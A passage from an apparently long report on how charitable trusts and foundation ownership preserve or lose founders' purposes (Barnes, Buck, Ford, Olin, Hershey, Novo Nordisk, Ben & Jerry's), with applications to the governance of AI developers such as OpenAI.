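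Opponents twice asked Ott to reopen the case. In 2008 he ruled that neither the county nor a citizens' group, Friends of the Barnes, had standing, and in 2011 he refused again. The new museum opened in May 2012 with the paintings hung as they had been in Merion. State funds were expected to cover about a quarter of the project's $200 million cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011).

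### Why the results differed

Both founders had tied their gifts to a place. Everyone in the Buck case treated Marin as part of the purpose, so the San Francisco Foundation had to meet the strict test for cy-près. In the Barnes case, Ott treated Merion as a detail of administration. The wording of the two documents does not fully explain the difference, since Barnes had been at least as specific as Buck.

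Money explains more of the difference between the two rulings, because judges are much more willing to relax a founder's terms to save a charity from failing than to make a solvent one more useful. The Buck trustees had plenty of money, and after Thompson refused their request they could still do everything the will required. If Ott had refused, he might have preserved Barnes's rules for a gallery that could not afford to open. Fisk University made a similar plea in Tennessee. It had promised the painter Georgia O'Keeffe never to sell the art she gave it, but it showed that it could not afford to keep the collection, and the court let it sell a half share for $30 million.

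The attorneys general also took different positions. In 1980 California's attorney general had raised the possibility that Marin might one day have more charity than it could use, but by the trial his office opposed the petition. So did the county, its charities, and the two trustees responsible for investing the money, Cook and Wells Fargo bank. Thompson therefore heard the San Francisco Foundation's witnesses under hostile questioning. At the main hearings on the Barnes petition, the trustees, the attorney general and Lincoln were on the same side, which left Ott to look for weaknesses in the case himself.

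Control of board seats shaped both cases before a judge ruled. Two dissenting board members stopped the San Francisco Foundation from using its variance power, which forced it into a public trial. Barnes's trustees also needed Judge Ott's permission to remove Lincoln's majority, but once Lincoln agreed to give it up, nobody with comparable standing was left to object.

Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. The San Francisco Foundation would probably have lost even with the attorney general's support, because the law was against it. The Barnes trustees might have won against a determined opponent, though they would have had to prove they could not raise the money in Merion.

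### How a safety purpose might fare

No court appears to have applied these tests to an AI safety purpose, so any prediction has to be inferred from the doctrines and the two cases. Successors would seldom need a court's approval to change a mission as broad as benefiting humanity, because they can reinterpret it themselves, so the tests matter mainly when the founder has stated a more specific purpose.

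Suppose a founder leaves a controlling stake in an AI developer to a charitable trust whose purpose is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The trust's terms require human researchers to review every safety test and the company to wait 90 days after the tests are finished before releasing a model. Fifteen years later, the trustees tell a court that technology has made these terms impracticable. Their chances of getting the terms changed would depend on what they meant by "impracticable".

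They might mean that the company now runs millions of tests a day and no human staff could read the results. This is a good case for deviation because human review was a means to safety, the founder probably did not foresee the volume, and automated review with human spot checks might serve the purpose better. But a judge could not easily tell whether the automated reviewers were reliable, and would need evidence from someone other than the company.

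The trustees might instead argue, much as the San Francisco Foundation did, that a safety-minded company would do more good if it kept up with rivals that release models without waiting. But the company could still obey the 90-day rule, even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and claiming that breaking the rule would produce better results should not be enough. The trustees also could not easily say that nobody had anticipated fast competitors, at least if the founder was writing in 2026.

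Their strongest argument would be that the company was about to fail because investors refused to put in more money unless it dropped the rule. The Barnes trustees won with a similar argument. Investors could create the emergency themselves by attaching that condition to their money, as the Philadelphia donors did. A careful judge would ask whether the trustees had looked for other money and whether a 30-day wait would satisfy the investors.

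But closing an AI company might serve the purpose of preventing harm, as Helen Toner suggested to OpenAI's executives in 2023, whereas closing the Barnes gallery would have defeated its purpose. A safety trust's trustees would have to show, rather than assume, that the company's survival made AI safer.

Successors could also try to replace the purpose by claiming that researchers had made AI safe, much as a medical charity might claim that its disease had been cured. That claim would be difficult to prove while new models kept appearing. If a judge accepted it, the Uniform Trust Code's looser standard would allow a wide choice of new purposes. Money meant for restraining dangerous systems might then pay for school lessons on using AI responsibly, because a court could plausibly find those lessons consistent with the founder's wishes.

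A founder can make all these arguments harder to win. Dale suggests, half seriously, that Buck's will could have stated that the Marin restriction applied whatever the estate was worth, followed by "I really mean it!" Similarly, an AI developer's founder could write that they expect faster competitors and reluctant investors, and want the waiting period to stay in force despite both. The founder could also specify which rules are part of the purpose and whether the company should close if it cannot afford to follow them.

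The founder would still need someone to oppose the petition in court. Lincoln University opposed the Barnes petition but settled before the main hearings. Several parties with separate interests defended Buck's restriction, including two trustees whom the San Francisco Foundation could not remove.

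## Foundations after their founders: Ford, and Olin's decision to close

The Ford Foundation's charter let its trustees do almost anything, so they did not need a judge's permission to turn a family charity in Michigan into an international institution. Conservative critics have cited the change ever since as the standard case of mission drift. The industrialist John M. Olin took what happened at Ford as a warning, and had the trustees of his own foundation spend all its money and close it.

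### How the Ford family gave up control

Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter dedicated the money to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", according to the foundation. The family may not have cared much about the wording, because it had another aim. EBSCO's *Ford Foundation* explains that the Fords could leave most of their wealth to the foundation, where the federal government could not tax it, while their children and grandchildren inherited the shares that controlled the company.

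Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947. The foundation then owned 90 percent of the Ford Motor Company's nonvoting shares (Unlocking the Airwaves, *Ford Foundation*) and had become the largest philanthropy in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, was its president. He and the other trustees asked a seven-member committee, led by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, how to use its money. The committee proposed an international program to reduce poverty and promote democracy, peace and education, and the trustees approved it unanimously in 1949.

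Henry Ford II also encouraged the board to expand beyond the family and recruited new members himself, according to *Ford and the Fords*, an Inside Philanthropy article by the historian Benjamin Soskis. In 1953 the trustees decided to move the headquarters to New York. Between 1955 and 1974 the foundation sold all its Ford Motor stock. It sold 22 percent of its holding in 1956 and gave $550 million of the proceeds to colleges, hospitals and medical schools. An encyclopedia entry, *The Ford Foundation*, describes these gifts as "noncontroversial" choices meant to answer anticommunist critics in Washington. Once it had sold all the stock, the foundation no longer depended on the family's company for income.

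The later programs were more controversial. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser who ran the foundation from 1966 to 1979, supported civil rights organizations, urban redevelopment and the creation of the public broadcaster PBS. Ford objected to some grants, including those to public interest law firms. There was also a family grievance. In 1973 the foundation refused three requests from Ford's brother Benson to help the Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group critical of large foundations.

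### The letter of 1976

On December 11, 1976, Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in a letter that surprised his fellow trustees. He was by then the only Ford on the board of 14. In a passage that the Capital Research Center quotes, he wrote that the foundation "exists and thrives on the fruits of our economic system" and was "a creature of capitalism". He found it hard to see any recognition of this in the foundation's work, and harder still in the universities it supported. He denied that he was playing "the hard-headed tycoon" who takes everyone in philanthropy for a socialist, and asked the trustees to examine their obligations to the economic system. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page a month later.

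In this passage Ford accused nobody of breaking a rule, but critics have read it as a verdict on the whole institution. *Why Not Start a Charitable Foundation?* (2024), on the blog Jane Takes On History, concludes that the foundation had "gone rogue". The critics' best evidence is Ford's later remark, on a 1980s recording quoted by the Capital Research Center, that he "made a big mistake on the Ford Foundation" and that it "got out of control and stayed out of control."

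Defenders answer that Ford had helped to give that control away. Joel Fleishman, a scholar of philanthropy and former foundation executive, argued in a 2017 book that the full letter shows "donor remorse" at the loss of power rather than deep disillusionment with the grants. Ford praised the foundation's "magnificent record of achievement" in the same letter. Martin Morse Wooster, a persistent critic of the foundation, concedes that Ford supported most of its early work.

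The defenders also argue that a charter dedicating money to the public welfare obliges trustees to decide what the public needs, and that the trustees of 1966 could reasonably give a different answer from those of 1936. Darren Walker, the foundation's president from 2013 to 2025, went further and claimed that Ford's letter supported his side. In a 2015 essay he argued that the foundation could best meet its obligation to capitalism by attacking the inequality that capitalism produces. Soskis, some of whose work the foundation has paid for, admires this as "rhetorical jujitsu", but it is hard to believe that Ford meant what Walker argued.

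I would separate two questions here.

The critics are right that the foundation moved far from what the Ford family would have chosen, but they have not identified a promise it broke. Henry Ford II was himself a successor, and the purpose his father wrote down for the foundation did not mention capitalism.

The foundation and the Ford family eventually reconciled, and the foundation's later leaders returned to the founder's interests, though no rule required either. The foundation gave $125 million to help bring Detroit out of bankruptcy, and in 2019 its board elected Henry Ford III, the first family member to serve since the resignation. Fortune (2024) put the foundation's investment in Detroit, surrounding communities and institutions linked to the family at nearly $380 million over a decade.

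### A purpose too broad to breach

As a trustee, Henry Ford II could see the accounts and would probably have had standing to sue, as the Robertsons did at Princeton. But the Robertsons could base their argument on a specific phrase, "careers in government service", while Ford had only "the public welfare". Crop research, civil rights lawyers and a television network can all plausibly serve the public welfare, and so could a campaign for free enterprise. The trustees could therefore change the program completely without having to meet the cy-près test for changing a charity's purpose.

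Critics of drift recognize the problem. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* complains that vague charters "offer little resistance" to later managers. DonorsTrust's *The Surdna Foundation* argues that another family foundation has drifted, but concedes that the foundation has the right to overrule the founder's relatives who oppose its direction.

OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", is narrower than Ford's because it names a technology, but it leaves what counts as a benefit just as undefined. Directors could cite it to defend releasing a model quickly or slowly, and publishing it for everyone to use or keeping it secret. Even removing "safely" from OpenAI's public mission statement was probably not a breach. An attorney general could enforce the specific duties in the 2025 memorandum, such as 21 days' notice of certain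 changes, much more easily than the mission itself.

### How common drift is

No study appears to have compared founders' written aims with later grants across many foundations, so no one can say how typical Ford is. Researchers have, however, measured related things.

Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, studied what happens to a foundation's spending when its last living donor dies. Galle followed about 6,200 foundations over time, using directories of large US foundations that covered 1960 to 1992 and 1998, listed donors and recorded whether they were alive. Galle reasoned that the date of a death is close to random and so unlikely to coincide with other changes.

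After a foundation's last donor died, overhead (the share of spending that does not go to grants) rose by about 12 percent, or roughly two percentage points against an average of 16.5 percent. The share of assets paid out each year fell by about 7 percent, or 0.6 percentage points against an average of 9.1 percent. Galle concludes that when no donor is watching, managers run foundations partly for their own comfort and security.

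A more innocent explanation is that donors may work for nothing, so the foundation has to hire someone when they die. Galle tested this by looking at foundations that went from two living donors to one, which would also lose unpaid labor, and found no statistically significant change. But the estimate was too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the main one. In a smaller sample with fuller accounts, overhead rose about 23 percent, while the fall in payout was not statistically significant. Galle suspects that managers also depart from donors' wishes when they choose causes, but the study did not measure that.

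Another study, described in The Conversation by one of its researchers, did look at the causes that foundations supported. It covered 424 family foundations that had lasted at least a decade, with records going back as far as 1955. Twenty-five years after their first recorded grants, 65 percent still supported organizations near the founder's home. Religious giving declined over the years, while giving to conservation, civil rights and women's rights grew, and the oldest foundations had changed most. But the researchers measured change from early grants, which doesn't show that foundations disobeyed their founders, because a donor who supported Catholic schools in 1964 might have changed priorities too.

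Bringing in outsiders also seems to affect a foundation's focus. Kellogg Insight's *All in the Family* (2012) reports on research by Razvan Lungeanu and John Ward into the 200 largest independent US foundations in 2007, of which 111 were family foundations. Out of 24 fields, the family foundations concentrated their grants in fewer than the other foundations did. Their giving was more scattered where relatives held a smaller share of the board seats, and generally where later generations had taken over. Because Lungeanu and Ward compared different foundations at one point in time, they could not show that new trustees caused giving to become more scattered.

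Founders' influence on family foundations seems to be fading. *Trends 2025* (2024), a survey by the National Center for Family Philanthropy, found that 63 percent of family foundations reported following the donor's intent "very closely" in choosing their focus, but that founders' wishes influenced giving less than in earlier years. The foundations were assessing themselves, so the 63 percent is probably too high.

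The direction of drift is more consistent than its size. Among the 424 foundations, the researchers saw movement toward progressive causes and none toward conservative ones. In a book quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A History of Mission Drift* (2007), Wooster calls the debate over donor intent "largely ideological." He thinks people who make fortunes tend to be more conservative than those who later manage them. If he is right, foundations drift toward the views of the profession that supplies their staff. An AI developer that hires its later leaders from the technology industry could expect to drift toward that industry's views, which may favor speed.

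### Rosenwald and Olin

A founder can try to avoid drift by writing a narrower purpose, but that purpose may become useless. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, liked to mention a fund that existed to provide baked potatoes. *Donor intent*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, repeats the example. Rosenwald preferred a spending deadline. In 1928 he added $2 million to his own fund, bringing it to more than $20 million, and directed the trustees to spend all of it within 25 years of his death.

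Julius Rosenwald doubted that any founder, himself included, could see far enough ahead to give useful orders. "Times are changing so rapidly it is impossible for us to predict" what later generations will need, he told the Jewish Daily Bulletin, and he thought those generations should provide for their own charities. The following year he argued against endowments, which he called "perpetuities", in two magazine articles, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*. He had no particular fear of outsiders. He had recently opened his board to people outside the family, with term limits for every trustee but himself, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

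Olin also decided to have his foundation close, because he doubted his successors. He had made his money in chemicals and munitions, and his foundation, which dated from 1953, supported conservative think tanks and university programs in law and economics. Henry Ford II's 1976 letter probably strengthened his decision rather than prompting it, as one Philanthropy Roundtable account describes. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Alternatives to Perpetuity* (2005) dates the decision to 1975. The usual story is that the letter persuaded him. In the Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, he concluded from it that if Ford's foundation could escape its founder's control with a Ford still on the board, his own could too.

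Olin told his fellow trustees to spend the foundation's assets within their own working lives. Most of them were business associates about a generation younger than he was, who knew what he wanted. The exception was William Simon, a former US Treasury secretary, who became president in 1977 at Olin's request and served until he died in 2000. Olin died in 1982 and the foundation stopped making grants in 2005, so people he had known ran it for most of the years between. The deadline worked by limiting how many times control could pass to someone new.

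The decision to close also let the foundation give more each year from a modest endowment. The endowment peaked at $118 million, according to Philanthropy Daily, but the foundation regularly gave away 18 to 20 percent a year, while US law requires private foundations to spend only about 5 percent. While the money lasted, Olin's trustees could give as much as a foundation roughly four times as large that spent only the minimum.

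Bill Gates has since applied the idea on a far larger scale. Axios' *Bill Gates will give away "virtually all" his wealth* (2025) reported that in May 2025 he promised to give "virtually all" of his wealth to the Gates Foundation, which will spend more than $200 billion and close on December 31, 2045. The charter had previously set the closure for 20 years after his death, according to B360's *Gates Foundation to spend $200 bn through 2045* (2025). Gates was 69 when he made the promise and would be 90 at the new date, so he may live to supervise the whole program. The change also shows that a closing date can move. Gates brought his forward, but trustees with the same power to amend a charter could postpone a closure to protect their jobs.

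### What an end date costs

A foundation that closes gives up whatever its money could have done later. According to SourceWatch's *John M. Olin Foundation*, James Piereson, who directed the foundation in its last years, warned before it closed that the ground conservative ideas had gained "can be quickly lost" without new money. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What is donor intent?*, which generally favors closing, adds that grantees may lose support partway through their work and that good staff are hard to keep when their jobs are about to end. Trustees can also ignore a donor's wishes before the deadline, and some foundations have followed their donors' wishes without one. Wooster, writing in Philanthropy Daily, recommends closing within 25 years of the founder's death but names the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation and the Daniels Fund as perpetual foundations that have kept to their donors' intent.

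A grant-maker can accept these drawbacks because other people do the work it funds. When the Olin Foundation closed, the think tanks and law programs it had supported could look for other donors. An AI developer does the work itself, so as its closing date approached, its researchers would leave for competitors and investors would not pay for profits expected after that date. Customers would hesitate to build on models that would soon stop receiving maintenance and security fixes.

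A developer that closed would also leave behind its most dangerous assets, including trained models, computers and technical knowledge, whereas a foundation that closes has spent its money. If the developer sold these assets, the buyer would have made no promise about safety. If it destroyed the models, its former staff could build similar ones elsewhere, as OpenAI's employees were ready to do at Microsoft in 2023.

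Setting an end date for only the guardian would be worse. If the OpenAI Foundation spent its fortune and dissolved, someone else would have to choose the company's directors and decide whether to halt a release. A founder could more safely set an end date for a separate fund that pays for outside safety research, because its grantees could continue their work after it closed.

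## Listed companies controlled by foundations: Hershey and Novo Nordisk

The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark each own less than a third of a company listed on the stock market, but have more than three-quarters of the votes. The Ford Foundation, by contrast, once owned most of the Ford Motor Company's nonvoting shares, which gave it income but no control over the company.

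### Control with a minority of the money

Both companies have two kinds of share, one with ten times as many votes as the other. If a company has 100 shares, 25 with ten votes each and 75 with one, a foundation that owns the 25 has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77 percent. The company can raise money by selling low-vote shares to the public, and nobody can take it over without the foundation's agreement. A family with the same shares might lose control when its heirs quarrel or sell, but a foundation has no heirs, and its board members usually choose their own successors.

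In 2002 the Hershey Trust had 77 percent of the votes and 31 percent of the common stock of the chocolate maker Hershey, Fox News reported. Fried and Reiter put the trust's current share of the votes at roughly 80 percent. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77 percent of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* (2025). The foundation owns about 28 percent of the capital through a holding company, Novo Holdings.

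Foundations like these control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018). They are rarer in the United States, partly because of tax law. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, by Eldar and Ørberg, explains that a private foundation that keeps more than 20 percent of a business can face a tax of up to 200 percent on the excess. Hospitals, universities and other public charities face few such limits.

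### The sale that Pennsylvania stopped

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, set up a trust in 1909 to pay for a school for orphans. In 1918 he gave it his controlling shares in the chocolate company, according to LexPlug's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The trustees choose their own successors.

On July 25, 2002, the trust announced that it had told the company's executives to seek bids for its stake. The trustees thought it was dangerous for a school to depend so heavily on one business. About 58 percent of the trust's $5.4 billion in assets was Hershey stock, according to PLANSPONSOR, a news site for pension managers. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

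The school's alumni and residents of the town of Hershey objected almost at once, as did Mike Fisher, the attorney general in the Barnes case (Education Week (2002)). Fisher, who was running for governor that year, asked a court to require its approval for any sale. The trust's lawyer, Jack Stover, replied that blocking the sale would interfere with the trustees' duty to the school. Fisher's deputy, Jerry Pappert, argued that they also had a duty to the public.

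Judge Warren Morgan granted a temporary injunction on September 4 to give himself time to consider the economic and social effects of a sale. It barred the trust from any agreement that "would or could commit" it to sell (Colins 2002, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*). The appeals court upheld the injunction, but it asked only whether Morgan had any apparently reasonable grounds for it. The trustees settled with Fisher and voted against selling (Komoroski). Morgan then dismissed the injunction as moot and ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice if it ever planned to sell control again (PLANSPONSOR). No court made a final ruling on whether the trustees had been entitled to sell.

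During the dispute, the Herald-Standard, a Pennsylvania newspaper, reported on a proposal to let trustees consider a community's interests before selling control of a company. Under the proposal, trustees would no longer have to assume they must always get the most money for their charity. The legislature passed a version of the proposal later that year.

The trust's votes had protected the company from hostile bidders for 84 years, but they could not protect it once the trustees themselves wanted to sell. The state then protected it, mainly for the benefit of the town, and it is doubtful that this helped the children. According to Fortune (2016), the company made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments by 2016, so the school was still heavily exposed to the risk that had worried the trustees in 2002. Robert Sitkoff, a Harvard law professor, told the magazine that the trust was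 exposing money meant "to rescue needy children" to needless risk.

An attorney general who supervises an AI developer could have similarly mixed motives. California's agreement with OpenAI requires notice before either headquarters leaves the state, which may protect Californian jobs as well as the attorney general's ability to oversee the company. A state might oppose a developer's move or sale in order to keep jobs, even if the change would make the developer's models safer.

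### Complaints about the trustees

The trustees' conduct has also caused disputes. Around 1990 the school's alumni association came to believe the trust was not using its money to help orphans as Milton Hershey had intended. The association complained to the attorney general, whose investigation supported the complaint, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School and Hershey Trust Company*. This led to a 2002 agreement on how to run the school and the trust. After the agreement changed in 2003, the association sued to restore the original terms.

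Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alumni association had no standing (*Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007). Attorneys general from several other states had filed briefs against the association. The trust deed does not name the association, and students stop being beneficiaries when they leave the school, so by the time most of them are old enough to challenge the trustees, they have lost the legal interest that might have let them.

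The disputes continued in 2010, when critics called some of the trustees' purchases wasteful. The next year, a former president whom the trust had ousted alleged serious financial irregularities in court. In 2016 the trust agreed to further reforms. It kept control of the company throughout, and the school stayed open, so the trust's structure had preserved the founder's gift but had not ensured that the trustees managed it well.

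### Novo Nordisk's new board

Novo Nordisk makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Fried and Reiter list four objectives for the foundation that controls it:

- to give Novo Nordisk and related companies a stable basis for their business and research
- to support medical research, including work on hormones and metabolism
- to support research hospitals' work on diabetes in Denmark
- to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

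They argue that the foundation achieves the first objective simply by keeping control, which deters takeovers and pressure from hedge funds. It can pursue the others only if the company keeps paying it.

In August 2025 Mike Doustdar replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive of Novo Nordisk, as part of an effort to revive sales of Wegovy (Deccan Herald). The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. He joined the company's board as an observer and expected to become a full director in 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

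The company's board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*. On October 21 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, would leave along with the vice chair and five other directors. Lund said the two boards had been unable "to reach a common understanding" (Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up, with former CEO Lars Sørensen tapped to*). Only the head of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees stayed.

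Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that shareholders had elected Sørensen as chair on November 14. The manager of Norway's oil fund abstained, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, had recommended abstaining. The company listed Sørensen as not independent, and he would chair both the company and the foundation that was supposed to oversee it. The foundation proposed him only for a limited period, and Novo Holdings said he would step down as its chair. The foundation held 77 percent of the votes, so it could have elected him even if every other shareholder had voted against him.

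The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of the company's board in 24 days, whereas OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within a week. The foundation was better prepared, because it had a former chief executive ready to take over as chair. Its aim was also easier for others to accept, since employees and investors would gain if the company sold more drugs. Altman's dismissal, by contrast, had threatened the value of employees' shares.

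### What the research on foundation ownership found

Two famous companies cannot show how foundation ownership usually turns out. Most of the wider evidence comes from Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, and several colleagues.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 Danish companies under foundation control from 2003 to 2012. It compares them with about 50,000 other limited companies, and separately with large companies and family businesses. The separate comparisons matter because the foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, compared with 38 for companies in general.

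A foundation-owned company had an estimated 30 percent chance of lasting more than 40 years, against 10 percent for other companies. This comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, because founders often create foundations when a company is already about 30 years old, so the foundation-owned group leaves out companies that failed earlier. But among companies that had reached 30, about 70 percent of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at 60, against 20 percent of the others. The study counted some mergers as failures to survive, so foundation-owned companies may have had higher survival rates partly because foundations seldom sell. These companies had no clear advantage over family businesses in avoiding closures and mergers.

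Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies lost about 0.07 fewer managers a year than other companies, after adjusting for the number of managers and other differences, in a sample where the average company had 1.2 managers. Without adjustment, foundation-owned companies lost more managers each year, but only because they employed more. A separate Danish study, *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023), also found lower turnover among executives and directors.

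The 2018 study gives some evidence that self-appointed boards react to poor results rather than keeping managers out of friendship or indifference. After a year of losses, the difference in departures between foundation-owned and other companies disappeared, and foundation-owned companies lost more managers than family businesses did. However, the data do not show who resigned and who was dismissed.

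**Profitability.** *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) examined profits, which the 2018 study did not. It used data from 2001 to 2020 on 296 listed companies from around the world, 97 of them foundation-owned, and matched each foundation-owned company with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies had higher profits relative to their assets, and investors valued them more highly. Economists who study incentives would usually expect foundations to do worse, because their board members earn nothing extra when profits rise.

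These studies cannot show that a foundation would improve a company that does not have one. Founders who choose this form of ownership may already run patient, well-financed businesses. Ideally, researchers would compare companies before and after a foundation took control, but ownership changes too rarely for this. Schröder and Thomsen tried several statistical corrections and got similar results, but do not claim that foundations are inherently better owners.

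Thomsen is similarly cautious in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (2026), a review for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary. The overall verdict is favorable, but Thomsen thinks selection probably explains part of the success, because "good companies" may choose foundations more often. Thomsen also warns that the research is sparse.

Foundations that own companies provided much of the money for this research. Nine of them, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped pay for the 2018 study. The published article left this out. Thomsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed it in *Corrigendum*, apologized, and stated that the funders had not interfered. It would be useful for researchers with other funding to try to replicate the findings, though none of this is a reason to dismiss them.

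### Why these missions are an easy test

The Hershey Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can each choose their company's directors, but their missions would lead them to use that power in opposite ways. If Hershey's directors decided to put much less sugar in its chocolate for the sake of public health, and expected profits to fall by a third, the trust would have reason to replace them, because the school it funds would receive less money. The OpenAI Foundation might have reason to praise directors who gave up a third of OpenAI's profits to prevent a dangerous release.

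Fried and Reiter think investors in OpenAI should take little comfort from the histories of Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because a guardian that needs dividends wants much the same thing as other shareholders do. Hershey's trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey's directors must also put stockholders first, because the company is an ordinary Delaware corporation. People who hope that a foundation will make an AI developer safe should worry for the same reason. Hershey and Novo Nordisk show that a guardian can keep its votes for generations, but they offer little evidence about whether it would use them to turn down a large profit.

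Fried and Reiter slightly overstate how closely the interests match. In 2002 other shareholders might have welcomed Wrigley's offer, but the state stopped the sale for the sake of the town, and Pennsylvania now lets trustees consider interests like the town's. Even so, the town wanted the trust to keep the profitable business that paid for the school.

Eldar and Ørberg draw a similar distinction across many more companies. Some nonprofits control a business to raise money for charity, as the owners of Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea do, but the profits may never reach the people they are meant to help. Other nonprofits control a business so that the business itself serves a social purpose, as OpenAI's nonprofit originally did. Outside investors may push such a business away from its purpose.

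The two pairs of scholars disagree about where OpenAI now belongs. Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved it toward the first kind, because the nonprofit now has a large stake in the company and a charitable spending program. Fried and Reiter think the conflict between mission and profit remains, because OpenAI's directors must still ignore profit when they decide on safety. Each view fits some of the company's decisions. OpenAI's foundation now has much the same interest as Hershey's trustees when the company sets subscription prices, but its mission and income may conflict when the company decides whether to release a dangerous model.

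### What supporters of foundation ownership reply

Supporters can answer that foundation-owned companies do more than pursue profit. Thomsen's review cites research in which these companies had better environmental and social ratings than similar companies, and kept up their efforts in both areas through economic crises. They also tend to pay higher wages. After Denmark extended parental leave in 2002, employees' leave grew by 1.3 to 2 weeks more at foundation-owned companies than at comparable family businesses.

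This is evidence that foundations tolerate some costs that other owners might resist. But the costs are modest, and companies may recover them because well-treated employees stay longer. None of these findings involves a company giving up its most profitable product.

Another reply is that a foundation can help a company's business by making it more trustworthy. When customers cannot easily judge quality, they may prefer a seller whose controlling owner has no personal gain from cheating them. Schröder and Thomsen found stronger results for foundation ownership in industries where outsiders know much less than the company does, such as the life sciences. Few customers can check whether an AI model is safe, so control by a foundation they trust might help a developer win business.

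This could align profit with safety more closely than Fried and Reiter allow for, but only where customers themselves benefit from the safety. A bank, for example, has good reason to pay for a model that protects its data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

The clothing company Patagonia is a better example of a company whose guardian has a demanding mission. According to Variant's *AI Governance*, a purpose trust holds all of Patagonia's voting stock but only 2 percent of the equity, while a nonprofit that funds climate work holds the other 98 percent. Nobody who controls the company would profit personally from selling it. But Patagonia has no outside investors, as Fried and Reiter point out. Its guardians can spend money on the environment without taking it from shareholders who expected a return.

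AI developers could find it hard to copy that arrangement because they need so much capital. Thomsen considers limited access to equity the main weakness of foundation ownership, since foundations avoid issuing shares that would dilute their control. Some studies have found that sales grow more slowly at foundation-owned companies. The 2018 study concludes that the model suits companies that can pay for much of their own growth. Hershey can pay for a new factory from its chocolate profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors to pay for computing power. A guardian with 77 percent of the votes could elect every director, but it could not make those investors provide more capital.

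## Ben and Jerry's: an independent board inside a multinational

The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got their power from a contract, not from shareholder votes like those that let the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation choose a company's board. When the multinational Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a board it did not choose could overrule it on the company's social mission and brand. The arrangement worked without open conflict for about two decades. Then the directors decided to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories, and by late January 2026 all of them had left the board.

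### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on issues such as military spending and gay rights. They kept control when the company sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999, the share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, which attracted buyers. In 2000, Unilever announced a $326 million offer (Unilever, 2000).

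A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors at will, but Unilever gave up that power. Nine of the 11 board seats went to independent directors, who chose their own successors, and the other two went to the chief executive and another Unilever appointee. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer later explained that the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation comes from Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the company's charitable foundation and the directors filed in a later lawsuit.

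The agreement and related documents divided authority as follows:

| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Finance, operations and anything not given to the board | Unilever |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors in good faith |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" and worked with the chief executive |
| New products, ingredients, marketing and trademark licenses | The chief executive, but the board could block anything it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity |
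| Donations | The board |

The board's authority was limited in practice because the directors relied on staff who answered to a chief executive appointed by Unilever. For example, the directors needed employees to post the board's political statements.

The mission was also open to dispute. Fried and Reiter count 11 priorities, on matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. The company's objectives could "evolve" if they stayed consistent with its "historical social mission", which its articles of incorporation called both "progressive" and "nonpartisan".

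### Two quiet decades

The directors often argued with Unilever during these years and sometimes considered suing, but the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board has said that it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. It also resisted cheaper ingredients. Ben & Jerry's released flavors in support of Barack Obama's presidency and action on climate change.

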